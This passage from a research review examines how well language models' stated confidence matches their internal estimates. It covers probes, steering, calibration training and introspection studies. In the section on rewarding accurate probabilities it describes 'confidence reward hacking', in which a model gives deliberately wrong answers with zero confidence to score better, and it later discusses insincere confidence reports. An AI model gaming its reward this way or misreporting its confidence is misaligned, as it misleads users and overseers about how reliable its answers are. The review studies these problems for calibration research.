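A low guessing rate doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at recognizing its errors. Suppose two models have the same knowledge and the same calibrated confidence on 100 questions. They are 90% sure on 50 questions and would get 45 of those right. They are 30% sure on the other 50 and would get 15 right. The first model answers everything, so it gets 40 wrong and its guessing rate is 100%. The second answers only when it is 90% sure, so it gets 5 wrong and declines 50. Its guessing rate is 5 out of 55, or 9%, but it would have answered 15 of the declined questions correctly.

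The abstention studies found similar variation. With the same warning in the prompt, DeepSeek declined 82% of the factual questions in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, while Gemma 3 declined 27%. Much of the difference came from their cut-offs, the answer probability at which a model is equally likely to abstain or answer, which was 74% for DeepSeek and 38% for Gemma. One can therefore infer little about a model's confidence from its willingness to answer without also knowing its cut-off.

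## Why does stated confidence depart from what the model's activations show, and can it be corrected?

A model may state a poor confidence figure because its activations contain no better estimate. Or they may contain a good estimate that the stated figure doesn't reflect, in which case engineers could correct the report without teaching the model anything new about its abilities. Miao and Ungar support the second explanation in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, where they argue that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit".

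### Two directions in the activations

Miao and Ungar studied Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They measured a model's accuracy on each question by sampling 50 answers and counting the share that were right. They then trained a linear probe to predict that accuracy from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. The prompt asked only for an answer and didn't mention confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the measured accuracy.

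Another probe predicted the model's stated confidence from its activations on a different prompt, which told the model to rate its chances of solving a problem without solving it. Each probe assigns a weight to every number in the activations, and these weights define a direction. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. The cosine between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably represents its chance of being right separately from the confidence it states.

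A cosine near zero is weak evidence for this. Suppose one probe reads only the first number in the activations and the other reads only the second. Their directions are at right angles, but if the two numbers rise and fall together across questions, so do the probes' outputs. As with Kumaran's two probes, random directions in so many dimensions would also be nearly at right angles. The probes were also trained on different prompts, and the network might represent the same estimate differently when it is about to solve a problem than when it is about to give a rating. Training two accuracy probes on different prompts would provide a benchmark. If their cosine were also near zero, we could learn little about confidence from the original result.

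In an appendix to the study, Miao and Ungar extracted ten predictive directions for each quantity, this time from matched activations, and tested how much information the two sets shared. The directions for one quantity explained at most 5.6% of the variation in the other. The best-matched combinations of directions had a correlation of 0.23 to 0.36 in most layers, so the signals were only weakly related. Removing the confidence directions also reduced the accuracy probe's predictive power by 4% to 28%.

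These tests support the claim much better than the cosine does, but they describe the mismatch more than they explain it. A probe that predicts stated confidence has to rely on whatever determines it, so if a model's reports hardly follow its accuracy, the probe will hardly use information about accuracy. The results would look the same whether the link between that information and stated confidence had broken, as the term "readout failure" suggests, or had never formed in training.

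The accuracy probe also produces only one estimate per question, before the model answers, so it doesn't measure confidence in a particular answer and can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question. Its estimate may partly reflect how hard the question looks, which an outside observer could also judge.

### Rating and solving in one prompt

Miao and Ungar also calculated the confidence direction more simply, by subtracting the average activations of low-confidence cases from those of high-confidence cases. They calculated the accuracy direction the same way. The cosine between the two directions reached +0.26 when the model only had to rate its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63 when the same prompt also asked for a solution. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the network treats the effort it puts into a hard problem as a sign of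 engagement, which inflates its confidence.

The combined prompt, however, told the model to rate its confidence first and solve the problem afterwards. The activations came from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning that could contaminate the rating. Preparing to solve the problem might have changed the activations, but so might the different wording at the end of the prompt. The cosines also come from different layers, 21 and 15, so the change within any one layer was probably smaller than the difference between the two cosines.

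Whether or not this interpretation is right, Miao and Ungar found that steering a model's stated confidence while it was also solving the problem reduced the model's accuracy. Their correction therefore handles solving the problem and stating confidence separately.

### Steering the number towards the probe's estimate

To find a direction that controls the stated number, they asked the model for confidence ratings under 11 different instructions, such as to assume it was probably wrong or to trust its reasoning. For each question, they subtracted the average activations behind ratings below 25% from those behind ratings above 75%, then averaged the differences across questions. The question's difficulty cancels out because each subtraction compares ratings of the same question.

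The resulting direction can raise or lower stated confidence on tasks other than the one it was calculated from. When Llama was steered with a direction calculated from mathematics problems, its average stated confidence on trivia questions ranged from 6% to 76.5%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. Directions from base models also worked in their instruction-tuned versions.

The correction starts with the probe's estimate of how likely the model is to solve the problem. The researchers then look up which steering strength usually makes the model report that probability, and apply it while the model rates its confidence. For example, if the probe's estimate is 40% and a strength of −0.3 usually leads to reports of 40%, they steer by −0.3.

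On mathematics problems, this reduced the calibration error by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6. But lowering every report by the same amount would also reduce an overconfident model's calibration error, so the improvement doesn't show that the reports distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Miao and Ungar's other figures allow a rough check. The answers' token probabilities were 68 to 75 percentage points too high on average, and apparently too high on almost every problem. The last column of the table shows the squared error that would remain after subtracting this average excess from every token probability.

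| Model | ECE before | ECE after | Squared error after steering | Squared error of lowered token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.024 | 0.036 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.035 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

Steering did better than this crude correction in Llama and Mistral, but worse in Qwen.

Even where the correction works well, the information in the new confidence score comes from a probe that the researchers trained on graded answers. They could have shown users the probe's estimate directly. The experiment shows that the activations contain a usable estimate and that steering can make the model state it, but the model hasn't learned to read the estimate on its own.

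### Components that raise the number

Zhao and colleagues looked for the parts of the network that raise stated confidence. The two models they studied could output any whole number from 0 to 99, so no single token represented high confidence. The researchers therefore subtracted the average logit of six low numbers, from 0 to 30, from the average logit of six high ones, from 70 to 99. Changes in this difference correlated with changes in the stated number, at 0.82 in Qwen and 0.73 in Llama. Because the difference varies smoothly, the researchers could trace which components contributed to it.

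Replacing a model's wrong answer with the right one lowered its preference for high confidence numbers in some cases, raised it in others, and hardly changed it in the rest. The search for components used only cases in which the model was much less confident in the right answer than in its own wrong one. When the researchers repeated the search on cases in which the right answer raised confidence, the ten most important components were all different.

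Most of the important components were in the middle and late layers. In each network, 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections were enough to reproduce at least 70% of the effect, and removing them eliminated 74–79% of the preference for high numbers. Eight of the ten most important components in Qwen were the same across three sets of questions.

In a control experiment, Zhao and colleagues replaced the model's wrong answer with another plausible wrong answer, and confidence fell again. The components therefore respond to whether the model had committed to the answer, not to whether it is true. The researchers suggest that these components may set the rating high by default. But the control doesn't separate a bias towards the model's own answer from a sensible estimate of plausibility, which would probably fall too, since a model usually gives the answer its knowledge favours and any replacement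 is likely to have less support.

### Better calibration with almost constant reports

Weakening ten of these components while the models produced their ratings improved calibration on PopQA, a set of questions about facts of varying popularity. Qwen's ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.111, and Llama's from 0.570 to 0.018. Nearly constant ratings can also have a low ECE, and Zhao and colleagues don't report AUROC, so we can't tell from these figures whether the ratings became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

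They do report the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A model that gets a share *a* of its answers right and always reports *a* as its confidence has a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*), which provides a benchmark.

Under the strongest steering, Qwen's ECE and Brier score were both 0.170. This would happen if Qwen reported confidence close to zero throughout and 17% of its answers were right. With that accuracy, always reporting 17% would give a Brier score of 0.141, only slightly worse than the 0.130 Qwen got under the best steering. Llama's Brier score was 0.161 when its ECE was lowest. If Llama got about a fifth of the questions right, as the scores suggest, always reporting 20% would have done equally well.

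A milder intervention left Llama with a higher ECE (0.063) but a better Brier score (0.146), so the resulting ratings must have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the ratings with the lowest ECE did. Part of the fall in ECE therefore came from making the reported confidences more alike. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama's best Brier score was 0.242, while reporting the average accuracy for every question would score 0.25 or better.

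Zhao and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, which passes every stated number through the same logistic curve. It reduced Llama's ECE on PopQA from 0.568 to 0.008, lower than any of their interventions achieved. A rising curve keeps the stated numbers in the same order, so it leaves the AUROC unchanged. The researchers present the improvement from their interventions as further evidence that these components affect stated confidence, and it is good evidence for that. They don't claim that their method calibrates better than Platt scaling.

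### When the answer appears to be the model's own

A model's stated confidence also depends on who seems to have given the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer already supplied. They tested each of the four options as the answer, placing it either in the model's own turn of the conversation or in the user's. When the answer appeared to be the model's own, confidence was on average 18 percentage points higher if the model stated a percentage and 27 points higher if it chose a phrase such as "somewhat high". GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 11 and 22 points.

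A model's own choice can be legitimate evidence for an answer, but the researchers had planted these answers, and at least three of the four options were not what the model would have chosen. The models' confidence in the four options should have added up to 100%, but it added up to between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared to be their own, and between 135% and 243% when they appeared to be the user's. Some of this difference may come from a slight change in the request, which referred to "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other.

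A simple proposed correction is to present the model's answer as if the user had written it, then ask the model for a rating. This reduced the calibration error for percentages by an average of 0.18. But only a quarter of the answers in this test were right, so almost anything that lowered confidence would have improved calibration. On school mathematics problems, where the models judged answers they had generated, the average improvement was 0.08.

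Merely seeing a claim may also raise a model's confidence in it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, call this suggestibility and expect it to be strongest when a model knows little about the subject. Such a model might give 60% to one birth year for an actor and, asked separately, 60% to another. For each of 1,000 trivia questions, they asked Qwen3-8B whether each of ten candidate answers was correct and took the probability it gave to "yes" as its confidence. Its confidence, summed over the ten candidates, was higher on average for questions it had answered wrongly.

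Wang and Stengel-Eskin's correction divides the confidence in an answer by the total confidence in that answer and its incompatible alternatives, if the total exceeds 1. A rating of 0.8 becomes 0.33 when two alternatives also get 0.8, but stays at 0.8 when the alternatives together get only 0.1. Because the correction can give different ratings to answers that Platt scaling would rate the same, it can improve discrimination as well as calibration. After averaging the result with agreement across samples, they obtained calibration errors that were on average 0.077 and 0.092 lower than the best alternative method on two sets of factual questions. The correction requires several more queries per answer, but no access to the activations.

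### Certainty as the default

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen3-4B, on stories in which an object is in one of three boxes. The reader can tell where the object is if the story rules out two boxes, but the question stays open if it rules out only one. On the open questions, the model was wrongly certain in 27% of cases when it could say "I don't know", compared with 14% when it stated its confidence in words and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

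Mazzaccara and colleagues found 20 internal features that pushed the model towards words such as "might". Suppressing these features in cases where the model had hedged correctly reduced the share of correct hedges from 99% to zero. Suppressing the 20 main features for certainty had no effect on its confident answers. They conclude that the model asserts by default and hedges only when a small set of features overrides that default.

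Strengthening the uncertainty features corrected 32 of 34 answers that were worded too assertively, but only about a third of the abstention errors and almost none of the errors in numerical ratings. In the numerical errors, the model already gave the rating "5" an average probability of 0.95, so strengthening the features couldn't change the rating. A correction that works for hedging phrases may therefore have no effect on percentages.

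The 80% figure may overstate the problem with numbers. The prompt asked how confident the model was about the answer to a yes/no question, but the model never stated an answer. Someone who was sure the story left the question open could reasonably have said 5.

### Rewarding accurate probabilities

Another approach is to train the model to state its confidence more accurately. Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and stated confidence has no effect on the reward.

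Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted the Brier penalty, the squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, from this reward. Suppose a model's answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports *q*. The average penalty is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the report, so the average penalty is smallest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 if the model reports 60%, 0.33 if it reports 90%, and 0.40 if it reports 100%. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between confidence and outcome would instead average 0.48 for a report of 60% and 0.40 for a report of 100%, so it would reward exaggeration.

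With the Brier penalty alone, a model can avoid being penalized by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. The reward for correctness removes the incentive to do this. If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model reports *p*, its average score is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². That is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0 for a deliberate error, so the model's best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and report its true probability.

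If the penalty counts double, the average reward is p(2p − 1). This is negative when *p* is below 0.5, so a deliberate error earns a higher reward on hard questions. With a logarithmic penalty, another proper scoring rule, and the same reward for correctness, deliberate errors earn more whenever *p* is below about 0.65. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) call this confidence reward hacking in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They prove which rewards prevent it and show that it can occur when models train on real data sets.

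*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same reward from abstention. In betting terms, there is a bet at every threshold *t* between 0 and 1 that wins 2(1 − t) if the answer is right and loses 2t if it is wrong, so it is worth taking only if the chance of being right exceeds *t*. If reporting 70% commits a model to every bet with a threshold below 0.7, its total winnings equal the reward for correctness minus the Brier penalty. An overconfident model loses on average on the bets with thresholds between its true probability of being right and the probability it reports.

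### What training achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs in two-thirds of the cases. The model's accuracy was 62.1% with the new reward and 63.0% with the ordinary one. The table compares several sources of confidence on these questions and on six other question sets the models had not trained on.

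| Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | ECE, other sets | AUROC, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, ordinary reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Stated, reward with Brier penalty | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| A second model that reads the question and solution | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Answer probability, ordinary reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |

The model with the ordinary reward scored exactly as if it had always reported 100%. The Brier penalty improved discrimination as well as calibration, so the model didn't just learn to report a lower constant. On the training questions, however, the ordinary model's answer probability still separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better. On the other sets, stated confidence was clearly the best of the four, but was still off by 21 percentage points on average.

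*RL-ARC* (2026) extends the idea by also using the confidence a model states during its reasoning. *ConfTuner* extends it to ordinary fine-tuning by adapting the Brier score, so developers don't need to supply a correct confidence figure for each example.

### Teaching a model from its own samples

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli tried to teach Gemma 3 4B to state, in a single attempt, a confidence that reflected its accuracy over ten attempts. The model first answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times. Cacioli then fine-tuned it to give its most frequent answer with a confidence ranging from 5% if none of the ten answers were right to 95% if all were.

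Cacioli had registered the plan in advance, including a filter that kept only questions on which the most frequent answer was right. The filter was meant to avoid training the model on wrong answers, but it also removed nearly all the examples of low confidence. The model learned to output 95% confidence almost every time. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, and its accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

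Cacioli then removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, which raised the AUROC on new trivia questions to 0.774. As a control, Cacioli trained the model on the same answers with the confidence figures shuffled among them, and the AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore came from the match between questions and confidence, not from fine-tuning in general. Cacioli describes the result as exploratory because the change came after the planned test had failed.

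The reports remained crude, with the model saying 5% or 95% in 992 of 1,000 cases. Its answers were right 22.3% of the time when it said 5% and 77.1% of the time when it said 95%. Accuracy was still about 7.5 percentage points lower than before training. The new reports were also still less informative than the original model's activations, on which a probe had reached an AUROC of 0.837.

"Self-consistency" is also a misleading name for what Cacioli taught the model. The confidence figures depended on how many of the ten answers were right according to an answer key, not on how many agreed with each other. If all ten samples gave the same wrong answer, the model learned to say 5%, even though the samples were perfectly consistent. The use of an answer key also explains why the ten-sample signal had an almost perfect AUROC of 0.999. The experiment shows that a model can learn to recognize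 questions it tends to get wrong, but it doesn't test whether the model can report how often its own answers agree.

### Why calibration doesn't reveal the source

All these training methods score the stated confidence by whether the answer is correct. A model can score well by reading an internal signal about its answer, or equally well by learning which visible features go with mistakes.

Suppose a model gets 90% of geography questions and 50% of chemistry questions right, and learns to report those percentages as its confidence without using any information about the particular answer. It would be perfectly calibrated, and with equal numbers of questions in each subject, its AUROC would be 0.74. This is higher than the 0.69 that Damani and colleagues achieved, although the two figures come from different questions and aren't directly comparable.

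In Damani and colleagues' comparison, the second model in the table saw only the question and the written solution, yet on the training task it did almost as well as the model that rated its own answers. Some of the prompts lacked a paragraph needed to answer the question, a useful cue that any reader could see. On the other question sets, the model that rated its own answers did much better. Damani and colleagues suggest that it may have benefited from sharing internal representations with the process that produced the answer, from reasoning about its uncertainty in writing, or from the way reinforcement learning works. Their experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

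Cacioli raises a similar possibility for Gemma. Nearly 85% of the training questions were ones the model always got right or always got wrong, so it may have learned what such questions look like.

To find out whether a trained report reads an internal signal, researchers need to separate that signal from the visible cues, for example by training and testing a model on internal values they have altered. They could also repeat Kumaran and colleagues' swaps of post-answer activations before and after confidence training. If the training taught the model to rely more on its stored assessment, the swaps should change its reports more after training than before.

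## Does a model know its own confidence better than an outside observer could?

A chatbot might say it is 99% sure of the capital of France and 30% sure of the population of a Norwegian village in 1890. Both numbers are sensible, but anyone who read the questions could have guessed them. A model can therefore be fairly well calibrated just by judging how hard a question looks. Privileged access would mean that its confidence draws on knowledge of its own state that an observer with the same visible evidence lacks.

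### Comparing a model with an outsider

The standard control uses a second model as the observer. Both models learn from the same record of questions that the first model got right or wrong, then predict the first model's results on new questions. If the first model predicts itself better, it has probably used information the second lacked. Binder and colleagues used this kind of control in 2024 to study predictions of behaviour in general rather than correctness, and found that fine-tuned models predicted themselves better than other models could.

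The first model might just be better at predicting, so researchers should also check whether it predicts the second model's results better than the second model does. Even a real advantage in predicting itself needn't involve any monitoring. A model asked whether its answer to a sum would be even can work out the answer internally and check. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, accept this as privileged access, but not as evidence that the model represents its own internal states.

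*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter comparison. It counts a model as introspecting only if its method of learning about itself is more reliable than any method available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less. The limit on computation matters because an outsider with a copy of the model and unlimited computing power could always run the copy and see what it does.

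If the two models do equally well, that doesn't rule out privileged access in the first, because they may succeed and fail on the same questions.

### Questions that every model gets right or wrong

Xiao and colleagues reported in 2025 that predictors trained on the past answers of several models judged correctness about as well as predictors built for a single model. This suggested that models know little about their own correctness that an outsider couldn't learn. In *Masked by Consensus* (2026), Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues suspected that models do have an advantage in judging their own answers, but that it was hidden because models often get the same questions right and wrong.

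One study trained probes on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B at the end of a question, before the model had written an answer. Each probe predicted whether one of these models, the target, would get the question right. Some probes read the target's own activations, and others read a different model's. The study used three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems.

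Across all questions, the target's own activations offered little advantage. An outside probe did about as well for two of the three models on factual questions, and for all three in mathematics. Gemma's own activations had a small advantage on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other two models, so they may just contain more information about the questions.

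However, any two models' results matched on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems. An observer who knew only which factual questions Gemma would get right could predict Llama's results with about 80% accuracy. A probe on Gemma's activations can therefore predict Llama's results by predicting Gemma's.

Ashuach and colleagues next scored the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Probes on the target's own activations did significantly better than outside probes in all nine combinations of model and factual question set. In mathematics, the outside probes did about as well or better. A plausible reason is that any model can detect a mathematics problem's difficulty from its structure, whereas recalling a fact depends on what a particular model has stored. In support of this, the advantage on factual questions was absent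 in the early layers and grew in later ones.

The advantage was small. The researchers put it at about 5% of the distance between the best outside probe's score and a perfect score. When they added a larger model, Qwen3 32B, the advantage on two of the factual sets was between 0.015 and 0.034 in AUROC. For Gemma on trivia questions, 0.034 was 6.8% of the remaining distance, so the best outside probe must have scored about 0.50 and the probe on Gemma's own activations about 0.53, neither much better than guessing.

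Choosing the questions this way also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. Suppose Gemma's activations contain a signal of whether Gemma remembers a fact, while Llama's contain only information about how obscure the question is. Over all questions, Gemma's signal helps predict Llama's results, because the two models remember many of the same facts. Where their results differ, that signal tends to predict the wrong result for Llama, so a probe on Llama's activations could do better without any private information about Llama. Some of the figures fit this explanation, such as those for Qwen3 32B on trivia questions, which imply about 0.46 for the best outside probe and 0.49 for the probe on the model's own activations. The study is therefore better evidence that some model-specific information about correctness exists than that every model has it about itself.

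Much of the probes' signal seems to come from the model's familiarity with the people and things in a question. When Ashuach and colleagues reduced each factual question to its names and nouns, probes kept 54% to 75% of their advantage over guessing. Some of that familiarity may be specific to the model, but an outsider could also guess that a model knows more about Paris than about a Norwegian village.

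### Judging one's own temperature

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly its tokens are chosen. In an earlier study, Comşa and Shanahan asked a model to write a sentence about elephants and judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted an accurate judgement as introspection if the temperature had helped cause it. Song and colleagues object that, by this standard, people would be introspecting when they read a thermometer to see whether they have a fever.

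They repeated the test with four GPT and Gemini models, asking for factual, neutral or "crazy" sentences. The models almost always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the actual setting. In a second experiment, models judged the temperature used for their own sentences no more accurately than that used for other models' sentences, and did no better than chance on either.

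These reports seem to be guesses based on the style of the text. But we can learn little about confidence from this result, because temperature takes effect only after the network has computed its scores for the next token. The network could detect the temperature only indirectly, for instance from tokens in the text to which it had assigned low probability. By contrast, the activations themselves can contain information about how well an answer is supported.

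### Reports that don't require looking inward

Singh and colleagues set two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. First, the report must depend on internal states beyond what the input reveals (privileged access). Second, it must come from a representation about another of the model's representations. The second condition is stricter than the second-order evaluation discussed for confidence, because a model can evaluate whether its finished answer fits the question without representing anything about its own activations.

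Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences about everyday conduct into two groups according to a model's activations, then showed the model some labelled examples and had it predict the labels of new sentences. A re-examination of the study tested simple classifiers that saw only the input, before any layer had processed it. In the version where the labels reflected the main patterns of variation in the activations, these classifiers predicted the labels as well as the model did.

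In another version, the labels came from a probe trained to detect unethical conduct, so the model could succeed by judging the conduct described. Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by training the probe on shuffled labels. The model's accuracy then fell almost to the level it would have reached by always choosing the more common label. This shows that the original success didn't require access to the model's own activations. It doesn't show that the model lacked such access, because an arbitrary pattern in the activations may just be hard to learn from a few examples.

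Confidence training faces the same objection, since a model can learn to predict its mistakes from the question alone.

### Explaining one's own decisions

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*) found better evidence of privileged access. They had models decide questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their decisions. Other models then predicted what the first model would decide about a similar patient, with and without seeing its explanation. If an explanation raises the accuracy of these predictions from 80% to 86%, it removes 30% of the errors.

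For the leading models in five families, a model's own explanations removed 30% to 36% of the errors, while explanations by models from other families that had made the same decision removed 28% to 33%. A model's own explanations did better in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The Gemma 3 models, which don't write out reasoning before answering, also had an advantage, so the advantage can't come only from private reasoning text. Still, the other models' explanations gave 88% to 95% of the benefit.

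Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, found no advantage for self-prediction in a related task. They trained two models with about 8 billion parameters to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change a response. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data. That training may explain part of the difference from Mayne and colleagues' result, because it let the outside model learn how the other one behaves.

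These experiments test what influenced a decision, not whether it was right. A model could correctly report that a patient's age changed its diagnosis without being able to tell whether the diagnosis was correct. Mayne and colleagues also found that explanations were more useful when the model stated higher confidence, but they didn't test whether an outside observer could have predicted that confidence.

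### Reporting an injected state

Researchers can rule out visible cues by changing a model's activations without changing the text. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, added a direction representing a concept to the activations at one of ten positions in a prompt, then asked the model which position they had altered, if any. They scored only the first token of its answer, so the model couldn't use its own reply as a clue.

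Models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families named the position where a concept had been injected in 54%, 44% and 66% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was low when the researchers wrote the concept into the text instead, and below chance when they added random directions of the same size. They also found two groups of attention heads, the components that move information between positions. Changing the output of one group made the models more or less likely to report an alteration, while changing the other affected which position they named. The models also made false reports, with Llama naming a position 37% of the time when nothing had been injected.

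This is good evidence that a report can depend on an internal state that the text doesn't reveal. But a model may need little access to its internal states to report an injection. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to find which of nine sentences they had altered in OLMo 3 32B. Early in the model's training, the probe was right 98% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. By the end of training, the probe was right 99% of the time and the model 90%. Even in an untrained network, the probe was right 37% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. A strong injection can therefore leave a trace that is easy to read, and a model that reports it may not be able to report other internal states.

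Models can also confuse an injection with an odd prompt. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the model's activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B often labelled these trials as injections. Even when given the option to report that the prompt had been manipulated, they couldn't reliably tell the two cases apart. They may have detected only that something was unusual.

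Zou and colleagues argue that detecting an anomaly with an internal cause can count as introspection. Their task also requires the model to name a position, which takes more than a general sense that something is wrong. The disagreement is partly about what "introspection" should mean, but on either definition the experiments concern an artificial disturbance, not a model's confidence in an answer.

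### Causal bypass

An accurate self-report may not depend on the thing it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained small models to report simple internal values, such as the activation of a single neuron. The reports were accurate on ordinary text. But when they replaced a neuron's value while the model was processing the text, the reports mostly didn't change to match the new value, except for some neurons in early layers.

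A model's report about its internal state can rely on something correlated with that state instead of the state itself, which has been called causal bypass. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the text mentions an animal. A model can learn to report a high value for that neuron whenever the word "dog" appears, and it will keep doing so after someone sets the neuron to zero.

Their remedy, interventional training, replaces the neuron's value with a random one and teaches the model to report the new value, so the word "dog" no longer reliably indicates what the value is. After this training, the model's reports followed altered values much better and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of text, such as Bengali. The ability didn't transfer to neurons or layers left out of the training.

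Confidence training leaves room for the same kind of bypass, but interventional training would be harder to apply to confidence reports. Researchers would first have to find the internal confidence signal, which may not be in any one neuron. Changing that signal after the model has answered also doesn't change whether the answer is right. If researchers lower the signal from 90% to 30%, a report of 30% would describe the signal accurately but could be a much worse estimate of the chance that the answer is right. They would have to choose whether the report should track the signal or that chance.

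Another approach compares the internal causes of a decision with those of a report. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained a model to make choices for fictional characters with random preferences, then asked it to state those preferences. Early in training, its choices mostly followed the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. The correlation later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report the preferences.

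Atkinson and colleagues estimated how much different parts of the trained components contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two patterns had an average similarity of 0.34 in models with accurate reports, but only 0.08 in models with inaccurate ones. Comparing an answer and a confidence rating in the same way would help show whether they share a source. However, the researchers studied lasting preferences, whereas confidence can change with every question.

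### When the question changes the state

A rating can draw on an internal state without describing what that state was before the question. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused and impulsive they were, from 0 to 9, at each turn of conversations on 100 topics. They compared the ratings with probes trained to detect these states in the models' activations. Where a rating had a clear positive association with its probe, probe readings taken before the question explained an average of 2.0% of the variation in ratings, and readings taken after it explained 13.6%.

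Asking the question typically shifted the probe's reading by about three standard deviations. A question about the length of the model's last reply shifted it just as much, so the change doesn't seem specific to questions about feelings. Steering along the probes' directions changed the ratings in most cases, which suggests the models used this information. But the rating was more strongly associated with the probe for the state being rated than with any of the other three in only 9 of 32 cases.

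There is better evidence that stated confidence depends on what the model computed before it was asked for a rating, since Kumaran and colleagues changed Gemma's confidence ratings by altering activations at an earlier position.

### Which results concern confidence?

Of the studies above, only Xiao and colleagues and Ashuach and colleagues examine whether a model knows when it is right. Ashuach and colleagues found at most a small advantage for factual recall and none for mathematics. They read the activations with an external probe, so they didn't test whether the model could state what the probe found. They also took these readings before the model had answered, so they didn't test whether an advantage appears once it has an answer to assess.

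The others concern temperature, reasons for decisions, injected concepts, neuron activity, preferences or affective states. They are useful for designing tests of confidence, but success or failure on these tasks may not carry over to confidence. A model might locate an injected concept without having any special insight into its errors, or fail to sense its temperature but still have a good signal of whether it remembers a fact.

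Damani and colleagues' confidence training comes closer to testing models' stated confidence. On unfamiliar question sets, the model that rated its own answers beat the second model by a much larger margin than the probes' advantage here, though access to its own state is one of several possible reasons.

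## What would a mismatch mean for honesty and oversight?

In the running example, a model assigns its answer a probability of 0.62 but states 95% confidence in it. A critic could call that report inaccurate, ungrounded or insincere, and each charge needs different evidence.

A confidence report is accurate if it matches the chance that the answer is right. If the model reports 95% and is right on 95 of every 100 answers like this one, the report is accurate and the answer probability of 0.62 is too low. The 0.62 alone therefore doesn't show that the report is inaccurate.

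A report is ungrounded if it is caused by something other than the state it describes. Suppose a model answers A and states 95% confidence, where the 95% describes how well its knowledge supports A. If researchers weakened that support inside the network and the model still stated 95%, the report would be ungrounded. It might still be accurate, because a model that always states 95% is well calibrated on any subject where it gets 95% of the questions right.

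An insincere report contradicts what the speaker believes. If the model believes that answer A has a 60% chance of being right, a report of 95% is insincere even if the true chance happens to be 95%. To check sincerity, researchers have to decide what the model believes, which they don't need to do to check accuracy or grounding.

### Which internal state is the belief?

The philosophical paper *Are language models rational?* (2024) proposes measuring how strongly a model believes a claim by the probability it assigns to "yes" when asked whether the claim is true. This "assent probability" comes from the model itself, varies by degrees, and determines what the model tends to assert. On this view, a model that states 95% confidence when its assent probability is 62% overstates its belief.

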